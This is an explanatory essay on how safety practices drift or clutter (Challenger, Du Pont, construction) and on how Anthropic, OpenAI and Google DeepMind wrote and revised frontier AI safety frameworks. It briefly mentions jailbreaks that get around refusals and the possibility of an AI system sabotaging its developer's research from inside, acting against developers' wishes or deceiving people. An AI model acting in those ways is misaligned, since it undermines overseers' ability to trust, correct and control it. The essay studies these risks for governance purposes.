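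A comprehensive system seems better suited to unfamiliar hazards, because it tells people to look for dangers that nobody has listed. Research on occupational safety hardly tests this. Cuts, falls and strained backs make up most injury counts, so a system could halve the risk of an explosion without visibly changing the total. Research on the chemical industry comes somewhat closer. Li examined accidents between 1995 and 2010 at facilities in Responsible Care, the industry's program of self-regulation, and found that requiring outside certification had no statistically significant effect. That is discouraging evidence on whether audited systems prevent serious accidents, though even chemical accidents are common enough to count, unlike the disasters that most concern AI companies.

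An AI company can still count the smaller failures that might lead to a theft, such as employees copying weights without approval or hired attackers getting into the system that stores them. People outside the responsible team should count these failures, as they did in Michigan, because Gagliardi and colleagues' interviews show how easily staff can record a check that never happened. The counts would cover only routes to theft someone had already thought of, and a more capable model might find another.

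## How do small compromises and excess rules weaken safety?

A safety practice that works when an organization adopts it can stop working years later, even if nobody decides to drop it. Staff may loosen it in small steps that each seem reasonable (drift), or managers may add so many other rules that nobody has time to follow it properly (overload). Incremental approaches are more obviously prone to drift and comprehensive ones to overload, but either can lead to both.

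### Why work moves toward the accident boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured everyday work as movement inside a space bounded by financial failure, staff overload and accidents. Managers press for efficiency, which keeps the organization away from financial failure. Workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, which keeps them away from overload. Both pressures move work toward the accident boundary.

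People often cannot see how close that boundary is, because organizations that do hazardous work usually have several defenses against the same accident. If one lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. Suppose four independent safeguards protect an AI company's model weights, each stops nine out of ten thieves who reach it, and thieves try ten times a year.

| Safeguards working | Attempts that succeed | Chance of ten years without a theft |
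|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | Less than 0.01% |

Dropping one safeguard makes theft ten times as likely, but the company would probably still go ten years without a theft. Its staff might conclude that the safeguard had never mattered and drop another.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the car ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The causes included extra equipment on board, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure and a changed docking procedure. People in different parts of the business made the decisions behind these conditions at different times, each trying to save money, and none of them could see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that in such a situation, preventing the final mistake would probably only delay the accident until something else set it off.

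Rasmussen considered three remedies. An organization can widen its safety margin, but people tend to adapt and use it up. It can run safety campaigns, but these work only as long as they continue. He preferred the third, which is to show people where the boundary is and let them practice working near it. An AI company could do this by testing each safeguard separately and telling managers how many simulated thefts each one stopped.

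The model's main weakness is its evidence, which came largely from investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators who start from an accident will nearly always find cost pressure and broken rules, since, as Rasmussen noted, workers practically never follow rules to the letter. To show that these pressures cause accidents, researchers would also need to count the organizations that faced them and stayed safe. Small steps can also lead away from the boundary, as they did in England's intensive-care units, which had national guidance and at least some figures on their progress.

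### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew. Rubber-like seals called O-rings had failed in cold weather, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. A presidential commission concluded that managers under schedule pressure had broken NASA's rules.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the case as an example of misconduct, then changed her mind. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she went through an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and found that many of the supposed violations had followed the rules. For years, engineers and managers had repeated the same five steps:

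1. Engineers found unexpected O-ring damage after a flight.
2. They officially recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They analyzed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

When the shuttle returned safely, engineers came to expect the damage and judged later damage against this new standard. Vaughan called this process "the normalization of deviance". Small increases add up quickly when people compare each one only with the last. If engineers accept 10% more damage at each review than at the one before, after ten reviews they accept about 2.6 times the original amount.

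In 1985, after a flight with extensive damage, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters. The project manager then waived it before every remaining flight until Challenger, without fixing the seals. At NASA, a constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed record that the review had taken place. Although the waivers looked to the commission like ignoring a rule, people followed the procedure each time, and it did not protect the crew.

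Senior officials were poorly placed to notice the pattern. Reviews at the lowest level involved thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the top level they had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer included the doubts or conflicting data.

The same thing happened before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, this time with foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that NASA hired more safety staff and improved its tracking of faults after Challenger, but that budget cuts later undid much of this. She also cautions about hindsight, because nobody can count the accidents that the reforms prevented.

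Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's account persuasive but thought she relied too heavily on the argument that people who followed the rules were acting in good faith. People can also follow rules to protect themselves from blame. Vaughan had limited access to events at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. When NASA asked Thiokol's engineers about the cold, they advised against the launch without firm data, which was very unusual, so they may have been more worried beforehand than the documents suggest.

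The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If Thiokol's engineers were worried but kept quiet, a company can prevent a repeat by protecting people who speak up. If everyone believed the seals were safe, the company also needs a fixed limit, set before the first exception, and someone outside the team to check each new decision against that limit.

### Why busy organizations stop improving

The manager of the booster project told Vaughan that his team was "getting buried under all this stuff" as launches became more frequent. Staff worked overtime to complete the required procedures, which left them less time to think about what the procedures were for.

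Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how this kind of pressure can sustain itself. They based their account on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. They use "capability" to mean how much a team gets done in an hour of work, which depends on its tools, skills and equipment. What they call the "capability trap" develops in five steps:

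1. Output falls short of a target, so managers press people to produce more.
2. Staff first work longer and take fewer breaks. When that is not enough, they cut the time they spend on maintenance, training and improvement.
3. Output rises at once, because equipment and skills take time to deteriorate.
4. Capability then falls, and output falls with it.
5. The shortfall returns, larger than before, and managers press harder.

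Suppose a security team spends 30 hours a week investigating alerts, at one alert an hour, and 10 hours improving its tools. Under pressure, it moves eight of the 10 hours to alerts. Output rises from 30 alerts a week to 38. But if neglecting the tools makes the team 5% slower each month, it handles about 29 alerts a week after five months and 21 after a year.

Managers often misread the early rise in output. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, pressure produces six extra hours of work per person each week. Two come from shorter breaks and the like, and four from skipped improvement work. Managers who see only the extra output conclude that staff had been idling, and overestimate the effect of their toughness by up to a factor of three. Staff then have good reason to hide their shortcuts, and engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

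A large new program can fail inside this loop because it creates work before it saves any. One company spent millions on a new product-development process, with formal reviews at each stage and compulsory project-management software. It wanted 50% more output within two years and started many new projects because it expected the gains. Engineers had to learn the process on top of their normal work, so they worked around it. One engineer said, "Someday I'd like to work on a project that actually uses it." Managers blamed a "Wild West culture".

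A small fix that treats only a symptom, such as repairing a faulty part without finding out why it was faulty, has to be repeated. Fixing the cause takes people away from production, so output falls before it improves. Managers who do not expect this drop may cancel the work and try another method. They also tend to promote people who rescue projects in a crisis over those who prevent one. Weir and colleagues gave a similar reason for the late adoption of preventive security practices.

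The chemical company Du Pont was in the trap by 1991. It spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. A team built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a role-playing game that let staff see planned maintenance first raise costs and later lower them. By the end of 1993, maintenance costs had fallen by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program and risen by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not.

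BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and kept going. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their former level. The members of one team had known for eight years how to stop the wasteful burning of butane. When they did it, the work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year.

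Plants were not randomly assigned to the program, and the Lima figures came largely from people involved in it. BP's threat to close the refinery may also have motivated the staff who stayed. Still, the cases suggest that managers need to protect time for improvement and expect performance to dip, whether they plan one large program or many small repairs. Lima combined the two approaches by giving 80% of its employees the same training and then having dozens of small teams choose what to fix.

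### When rules take effort without reducing risk

Safety rules can take up time that people need for safety. In 2018, the safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to procedures, documents, roles and activities carried out in the name of safety that do not make the work safer. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three ways that clutter arises: organizations duplicate a task, extend a rule to people who do not face the danger, or specify a simple precaution in far too much detail.

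Safety clutter accumulates because adding a rule is easier than removing one. After an accident, managers are under pressure to do something, and a new form is quick to introduce. Removing a form means taking responsibility for whatever happens next. A researcher quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* said that managers in the organizations the research team studied did not need evidence to add an activity. A company that responds to each incident with one more small fix can end up with a large rulebook that nobody planned.

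For *Decluttering Safety*, Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from across the Australian construction industry. One union representative described instructions for safe work that ran to 32 pages. An employers' representative said that companies knew nobody read the longest instructions, so they added a short risk-assessment card with much of the same content. One contractor had four or five outside auditors a year, who disagreed about what its safety system should contain.

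Raheemy and colleagues held focus groups with 29 construction experts and spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites. They concluded that clutter is usually a feature of an activity rather than the whole activity, and sorted it into four groups. The questions below are one way to look for each.

| Family | Question to ask | Example from construction |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Would fewer steps do the same job? | A crew heard about the same heat hazard in three meetings on one day |
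| Irrelevant | Do the right people do this at the right time, and does anyone use the result? | One person received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read |
| Inaccessible | Can staff find the part that matters? | Lessons from past incidents sat in quarterly files without bookmarks or tags |
| Invalid | Is the reason for the rule still true? | A site's introductory training covered work that the job no longer involved |

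An organization can often fix the first three kinds by redesigning the activity, and should usually remove the invalid kind. But Raheemy and colleagues recorded what people considered useless and did not measure accidents. Workers may be wrong about which precautions protect them, particularly against dangers they have never faced.

In *What is safety clutter*, an episode of their podcast, Rae and Provan suggest judging an activity by its "contribution" (whether it reduces risk), "confidence" (how sure people are that it does) and "consensus" (whether they agree). Agreement alone is weak evidence, because a whole organization can share a false belief, as NASA did. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe activities that make people confident of safety without good grounds. One way to expose such a check is to ask whether its result would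 change if the safeguard were broken. A company can test this by planting a harmless fault and seeing whether the check catches it.

### When is a duplicate check worth keeping?

Removing clutter can also be dangerous. A backup looks useless until the main safeguard fails, so a company that removes whatever seems unused may lose its protection against the worst accidents. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested the effects of removing supposedly useless safety practices.

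When two activities perform the same function, one is unnecessary only if the other never fails. Rae omits this condition in the podcast's notes, saying that at least one of the two is unnecessary. Suppose two engineers review 1,000 changes to an AI company's access controls, and 100 of the changes contain a serious fault. The first engineer catches 90 faults. The second, if equally good and working independently, catches nine of the remaining ten. The second review would find something new less than 1% of the time and look like clutter, yet it would cut missed faults from ten to one.

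If a second engineer signs whatever the first approved, the second review catches nothing and may make the first engineer less careful. Duplicate safeguards also protect much less if the same event can defeat both. NASA's staff accepted damage to the O-rings partly because each joint had a backup ring, but cold weather affected both rings.

Before removing a duplicate safeguard, a company can therefore check whether that safeguard has caught problems the other missed, and whether one cause could disable both. If real faults are too rare to show this, planting some deliberately can help. The company could also remove the duplicate from one team first and set a date to review the result, which would limit the damage from a mistake. But it would learn little about rare disasters from such a trial.

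### Four signs to monitor

An organization can look for drift and clutter in records it probably already has. The following signs are better used as reasons to investigate than as a safety score, because each can have an innocent explanation and none of the studies above tested whether they predict accidents.

| Sign | Worrying pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions granted | Managers keep renewing the same exception | The rule does not fit the work |
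| Overdue fixes | The most serious ones get older while the total falls | Staff are already building a larger replacement |
| Rules revised just before they would apply | Most late changes loosen the rule | New tests showed that the old limit was wrong |
| Tasks done only for audit | Records surge before an inspection, and nobody uses them afterward | Staff are writing up checks they did on time |

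Every exception needs an end date and a named person who must justify renewing it. Before the 2023 break-in, Microsoft had paused replacing its signing keys with no such deadline for revisiting the decision. Reviewers should also compare each exception with both the original rule and the last exception, since the gradual change at NASA was visible only over many flights.

An AI company may rewrite its safety policy just before a release because its tests revealed something new, or because the old policy would have delayed the release, so timing alone does not show that the change is wrong. The company can help outsiders tell which reason applies by publishing the old and new wording together, with the evidence for the change and the name of whoever approved it. Outsiders may have similar doubts about a clause that lets a company relax its safeguards if competitors do, so the company can say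 in advance what evidence would justify using it.

Managers need to read these signs together, because people can improve one number at the expense of another. A team told to reduce exceptions can loosen the rule until it no longer needs any, and a team told to clear overdue fixes can extend the deadlines or close the easy fixes first. Someone outside the team should look into a sudden improvement as carefully as a decline.

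## What happened when AI companies set their safety frameworks in advance?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frontier safety frameworks for models that nobody had built yet. Over the next two years, they revised the frameworks several times as they tested stronger models against them. Some revisions corrected mistakes in the original plans, while others loosened a promise shortly before the company would have had to give something up to keep it.

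### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy covered only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Anthropic, 2023).

Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An ASL-1 model, such as a chess program, posed no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not much more useful to an attacker than a search engine. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help.

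Each level required two kinds of safeguard. For an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have protections against theft of the weights in place before training, and had to show before release that experts could not get the model to help cause a catastrophe. The company promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models advanced faster than its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

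A model might become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic built in a margin. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and also every three months. It aimed to set each test to trigger a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be at only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

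If a test raised the alarm before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would take the following steps:

1. Pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
2. If it had, write a better test and update the policy before resuming.
3. If the model really was close to the next level, wait until the safeguards for that level were in place.
4. If the model had already passed it, lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them.

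Anthropic's 2023 framework planned only one AI Safety Level (ASL) in detail. Anthropic did not define ASL-4, because it expected any definition written in 2023 to be wrong by the time it was needed. It promised to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before its first ASL-4 model, and so on. It called these "iterative commitments" and compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". The design resembles Etzioni's mixed scanning, in that Anthropic made one broad decision (no model without matching safeguards) and left the details to be filled in one level at a time.

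### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind designed theirs

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), three months later. Testers would grade a model separately, from low to critical, in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. They would grade it once without its safeguards and once with them.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
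|---|---|---|
| What the company graded | The model as a whole | Four dangers separately |
| When it would test | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | As often as needed, including every twofold increase in effective compute |
| Condition for release | Safeguards for the model's level are working | Risk with safeguards is medium or lower |
| Condition for further development | Weights are secure enough for the model's level | Risk with safeguards is high or lower |
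| Who could change the policy | The board, after consulting an outside trust | Company leaders, whom the board could overrule |

OpenAI also promised independent audits of its test results, safety drills at least once a year, and a continuing search for dangers that nobody had listed. A Safety Advisory Group of staff would make recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and could do so without consulting the group.

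In an early review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the framework and OpenAI's willingness to revise it. But thezvi found it vague in places, thought its critical thresholds were too high, and warned that it depended on people honoring its spirit instead of gaming the measurements.

One part of the design turned out to be wrong. OpenAI planned to measure how dangerous a model was with its safeguards by running the same tests again on the protected version. But a model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score low on these tests even if a user can get the dangerous answers with a "jailbreak", wording that gets around the refusal. OpenAI dropped the method in 2025 and called it flawed.

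Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" in areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further improvement. It would draw up a response plan only after a model set off an early warning, so it settled less of its response in advance than Anthropic did.

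### Anthropic's first year of compliance

Anthropic reviewed its own conduct after a year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways in which it fell short:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although one reading of the policy required it to update the policy first.
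- Some of its tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- In one area, its testers had not designed the tests to provide the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that the three-day delay, the weak tests and the missing safety margin did not make its models meaningfully less safe. The delay was trivial, but the weak tests could have hidden a dangerous ability. The missing margin exposed a flaw in the plan itself, because Anthropic had promised a precise safety buffer that its researchers did not know how to measure.

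In October 2024, version 2.0 of the policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of testing well. The new version also dropped the sixfold margin and stopped naming the exact tests in advance, because the company's best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

These reasons are plausible, and a rushed test that misses a danger may be worse than a careful one done later. But a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient would also have missed it and then doubled it. The extension gave users and developers twice as long to find better ways of using a model before anyone fully retested it. The company still had to retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which limited the harm from the longer interval when a new model was much larger than the last.

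The rewrite also made the policy stricter in one way, at least on paper. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would now act as though the model had crossed it and apply the stronger safeguards.

### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024. They included filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring to catch what the filters miss, and a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks quickly. Seven months later, the company first applied the ASL-3 standard when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun the work in anticipation of future models, although its most recent model at the time did not need the protections. Supporters say the main advantage of planning ahead is that work on safeguards can begin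 before they are needed, as it did here.

In the months before the release, however, Anthropic had changed two of its promises. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records both.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building a model at the level below. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In the same update, Anthropic described some abilities that would require more than ASL-3 safeguards, such as substantially helping a government's weapons program, but left the safeguards for them to a later version.

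Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the summary on its version history page, so it was public but easy to miss. The change also weakened the part of the original design meant to keep planning one step ahead of the models.

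The other change took effect on May 14, about a week before the release. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded any "sophisticated" insider, which it defined as someone who has access to the systems that process model weights or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic would still guard against theft by employees without such access.

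Anthropic called the revision minor and gave a reason for each danger the standard addressed. For weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak that worked on every request was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. It added that few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, it worried mainly that an AI system might sabotage the company's work from inside, which would not require theft.

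Critics objected that Anthropic had loosened its standard just before it had to meet it. They also pointed out that outsiders could not judge whether the change was minor without knowing how many employees could get the relevant access. Anthropic's argument about weapons is also weakened by the fact that a single employee could give large numbers of people an unguarded model by posting the weights online. The argument therefore depends on this being very unlikely. Anthropic may have been right that it was, but it published no estimate.

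The timing fits one of the warning signs of drift. Anthropic published the new wording and its reasons before the release, but it did not publish evidence that would let an outsider tell whether it made the change because it understood the threat better or because it could not otherwise meet a deadline.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. It gave several reasons, including that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up.

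The most visible change was from four levels of risk to two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI explained in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the low and medium levels "were not operationally involved" in its work. The change had a limited effect because the old rules required action only when a model moved from medium to high or from high to critical, and both boundaries remained.

OpenAI changed much more about how it would decide that a High model was safe to release. The old framework required a grade of medium or lower with safeguards in place. The new one requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group and then company leaders judge whether they do. The new standard avoids the misleading repeat tests, but it is harder to fail. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the new version, calls the standard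 "super vague" and notes that the same phrase could be used for any dangerous capability.

OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as one of its tracked dangers. It argued that the problem needed solutions across society and did not meet its definition of severe harm. That definition now required thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with political manipulation by enforcing its usage rules and investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported the objection that testing whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy had become voluntary. The critical commentary considered the removal reasonable, though its author remained somewhat worried about models that deceive people.

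OpenAI also weakened two promises about checking. It gave safety drills a lower priority, saying that continuous attacks on its own safeguards would be more durable. It had also promised independent audits of its tests, but now promised outside testing only when it judged that a release warranted it. The commentary calls the new wording "weaker but more honest" because its author believes OpenAI had ignored the original promise.

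The rewrite gave company leaders more room to decide what counted as safe enough, but other parts of it were stricter or clearer. The old framework had one sentence about models that might act against their developers' wishes. The new one discusses this risk at length and extends some safeguards to models that OpenAI uses only inside the company. It also commits OpenAI to halt development of any model that reaches a Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

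### Competitor clauses

The new framework also contained a competitor clause, which lets a company lower its safeguards if rivals do not match them. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much good its own safeguards could do.

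OpenAI attached conditions. Before lowering its own safeguards, it would have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a system and find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would then have to announce the change, keep its protections stronger than the rival's, and share information to prove that they were stronger.

Fortune reported criticism of this clause too, but one critical commentator thought it was a good addition. Promising to disclose a reduction is better than making one silently, and a company with an agreed way to admit that its safeguards are inadequate may be more willing to admit it. The commentator did not trust OpenAI to stay more careful than its rivals.

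Anthropic had moved in the same direction. In 2023 it refused to count other companies' models as part of the normal level of risk, saying that doing so could start a "race to the bottom". Its policy allowed it to loosen its requirements substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. By May 2025 the policy contained a broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk for the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act, but unlike OpenAI it did not promise to remain safer than the rival.

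Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework likewise noted that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

Researchers at GovAI, an organization that studies AI governance, have argued, much as the Frontier Model Forum does, that judging risk relative to competitors can erode standards. Suppose one unprotected model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and each further unprotected model adds a tenth of a percentage point. Every company that drops its safeguards can truthfully say that it has barely changed the total, but after ten have done so, the chance is 2%. Each company would be measuring its decision against a standard that earlier decisions had already lowered, like the engineers who compared each damaged O-ring with the last one.

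OpenAI's promise to remain safer than the rival limits this process. If two companies both kept such a promise, neither could use the other's reductions to justify going even lower. But the least careful developer would still determine how far the others could lower their safeguards, and companies often know little about their rivals' protections, especially for models in development. A clause that requires rigorous confirmation may therefore be hard to use honestly.

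The argument for these clauses is that safeguards have drawbacks, and a filter on one model prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. This is more convincing for some safeguards than for others. If a free rival model explains how to make a weapon, a filter on that subject becomes less useful, but a company's own model is no less likely to sabotage the company's research.

### What did the policy change inside Anthropic?

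Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of how the policy affected daily work. He helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023, later advised Anthropic on carrying out its policy, and joined the company full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main responsibility. He also spent about a year pushing for the 2026 rewrite and led the work on it, so he had a stake in showing that the old version needed replacing, which perhaps makes his account of its successes more persuasive.

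The clearest success was making models more resistant to jailbreaks by novices seeking help to make chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized a new kind of filter largely because the policy put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks.

Besides building the filter, staff had to fit it into the company's products, keep it fast and cheap, respond to customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to Claude used it too. This work involved many departments with other priorities. Because the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal, staff could get help from colleagues who might otherwise have put the work off. In this case the policy worked as a forcing function, a public goal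 or rule that makes an organization finish work it would otherwise postpone.

Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. The report was a modest but useful defense against the gradual erosion of those safeguards. Karnofsky recalls that when people later proposed weakening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next report.

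He is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Strong protection on a few subjects took time that Anthropic could have spent on moderate protection across many more. No other company serves as a comparison, so nobody can say how far Anthropic would have gotten without the policy.

The policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to expand its security staff faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once. Karnofsky considers those limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company more broadly. If so, this was the reverse of the earlier example, in which small filter repairs crowded out weight protection.

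Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop a technically skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky regards as unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required much less, and he thinks the company probably met that lower standard even without the new limits on outgoing data. The May 2025 revision adopted the easier reading. That makes the revision look less like a sudden retreat, but the company had worked toward a published standard for more than a year while its staff disagreed about how hard it was to meet.

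The policy worked worst when the next standard was unrealistic to meet. Staff generally understood the levels above ASL-3 to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. By early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need that protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. This goal did not create the urgency that ASL-3 had. Staff could try ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

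Anthropic's old policy also put pressure on the tests. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A finding that a model had reached that level could therefore greatly damage the company. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he was part of the process and is not well placed to judge.

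The pressure was more worrying because the evidence was becoming less clear. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. A strict penalty works best when the test that triggers it is objective, because a severe penalty gives people a reason to judge favorably when the result depends on their judgment. Later that month, Anthropic announced a rewritten framework that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026).

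### Did the frameworks promise more than tests could show?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, has criticized these frameworks for implying confidence that nobody can justify. A company that matches a threshold with a safeguard suggests that it knows roughly where a danger begins, can tell when a model reaches that point, and knows what will contain the danger.

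The companies' experience supports much of this criticism. Anthropic had to abandon its sixfold margin because it could not measure it. OpenAI's 2025 framework treats the results of any one round of testing as the least a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. But a company deciding whether a release is safe needs to know the most a model can do. The critical commentary suggests adding a cautious margin to the test results, but the company would then have to measure that margin, which Anthropic could not do.

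Claude Opus 4 seems to have entered a wide gray area between low and high risk instead of crossing a clear threshold. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after substantial research that included a large randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

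Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a bigger problem for some uses of the threshold than for others. Anthropic could respond sensibly to this uncertainty because it had already designed the safeguards and could switch them on without proof that they were needed. An uncertain threshold can therefore be good enough to prompt preparation, but it is a much weaker basis for telling the public that a model below it is safe, or for expecting a company to stop work worth billions of dollars.

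### Can outsiders tell whether companies keep their promises?

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. In 2025, Wang and co-authors tried to judge companies from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They studied a separate set of eight promises that AI companies had made to the US government from July 2023 onward, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. They wrote a detailed scoring guide for each promise and graded 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behavior.

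OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54%.

A company with excellent security for its weights would score zero if it published nothing about it, the same as a company with no security. A company that described its plans well might score better than one that had done more but disclosed less. The study is therefore better evidence about whether outsiders can check these promises than about whether companies kept them. It also covers broader and vaguer promises than the frameworks do, so its scores cannot show whether a detailed framework improves compliance.

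Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some security measures secret, since a full description could help a thief, but they can still let outsiders check their work. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. The critical commentary on OpenAI's framework proposes a more informative test in which a company hires capable attackers and reports what kind of attack they tried and whether they succeeded.

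## Are near-term goals and regular revision better than fixed commitments?

Anthropic's rewritten policy, version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026. It dropped the promise to pause when safeguards fell behind, and introduced public goals with dates and regular risk reports in its place. This moved the company toward an incremental approach, and the first nine months provide some evidence of how well that approach works.

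### What version 3.0 changed

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that this could backfire. If one careful company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would become less able to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

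For each dangerous capability, version 3.0 therefore lists two sets of safeguards: those Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and those it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ greatly for AI that can automate research. The industry list includes protection against thieves backed by the most capable states, and controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily get around. Anthropic's list includes research projects on security, better records of its AI development, and published reports, but it does not guarantee how safe such a model would be.

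The duties that remain unconditional are mostly procedural. Anthropic must:

- keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as those it introduced in May 2025;
- publish a risk report every three to six months;
- maintain a public roadmap of safety goals and report whether it meets them;
- commission an outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures;
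- let staff report breaches anonymously and protect them from retaliation.

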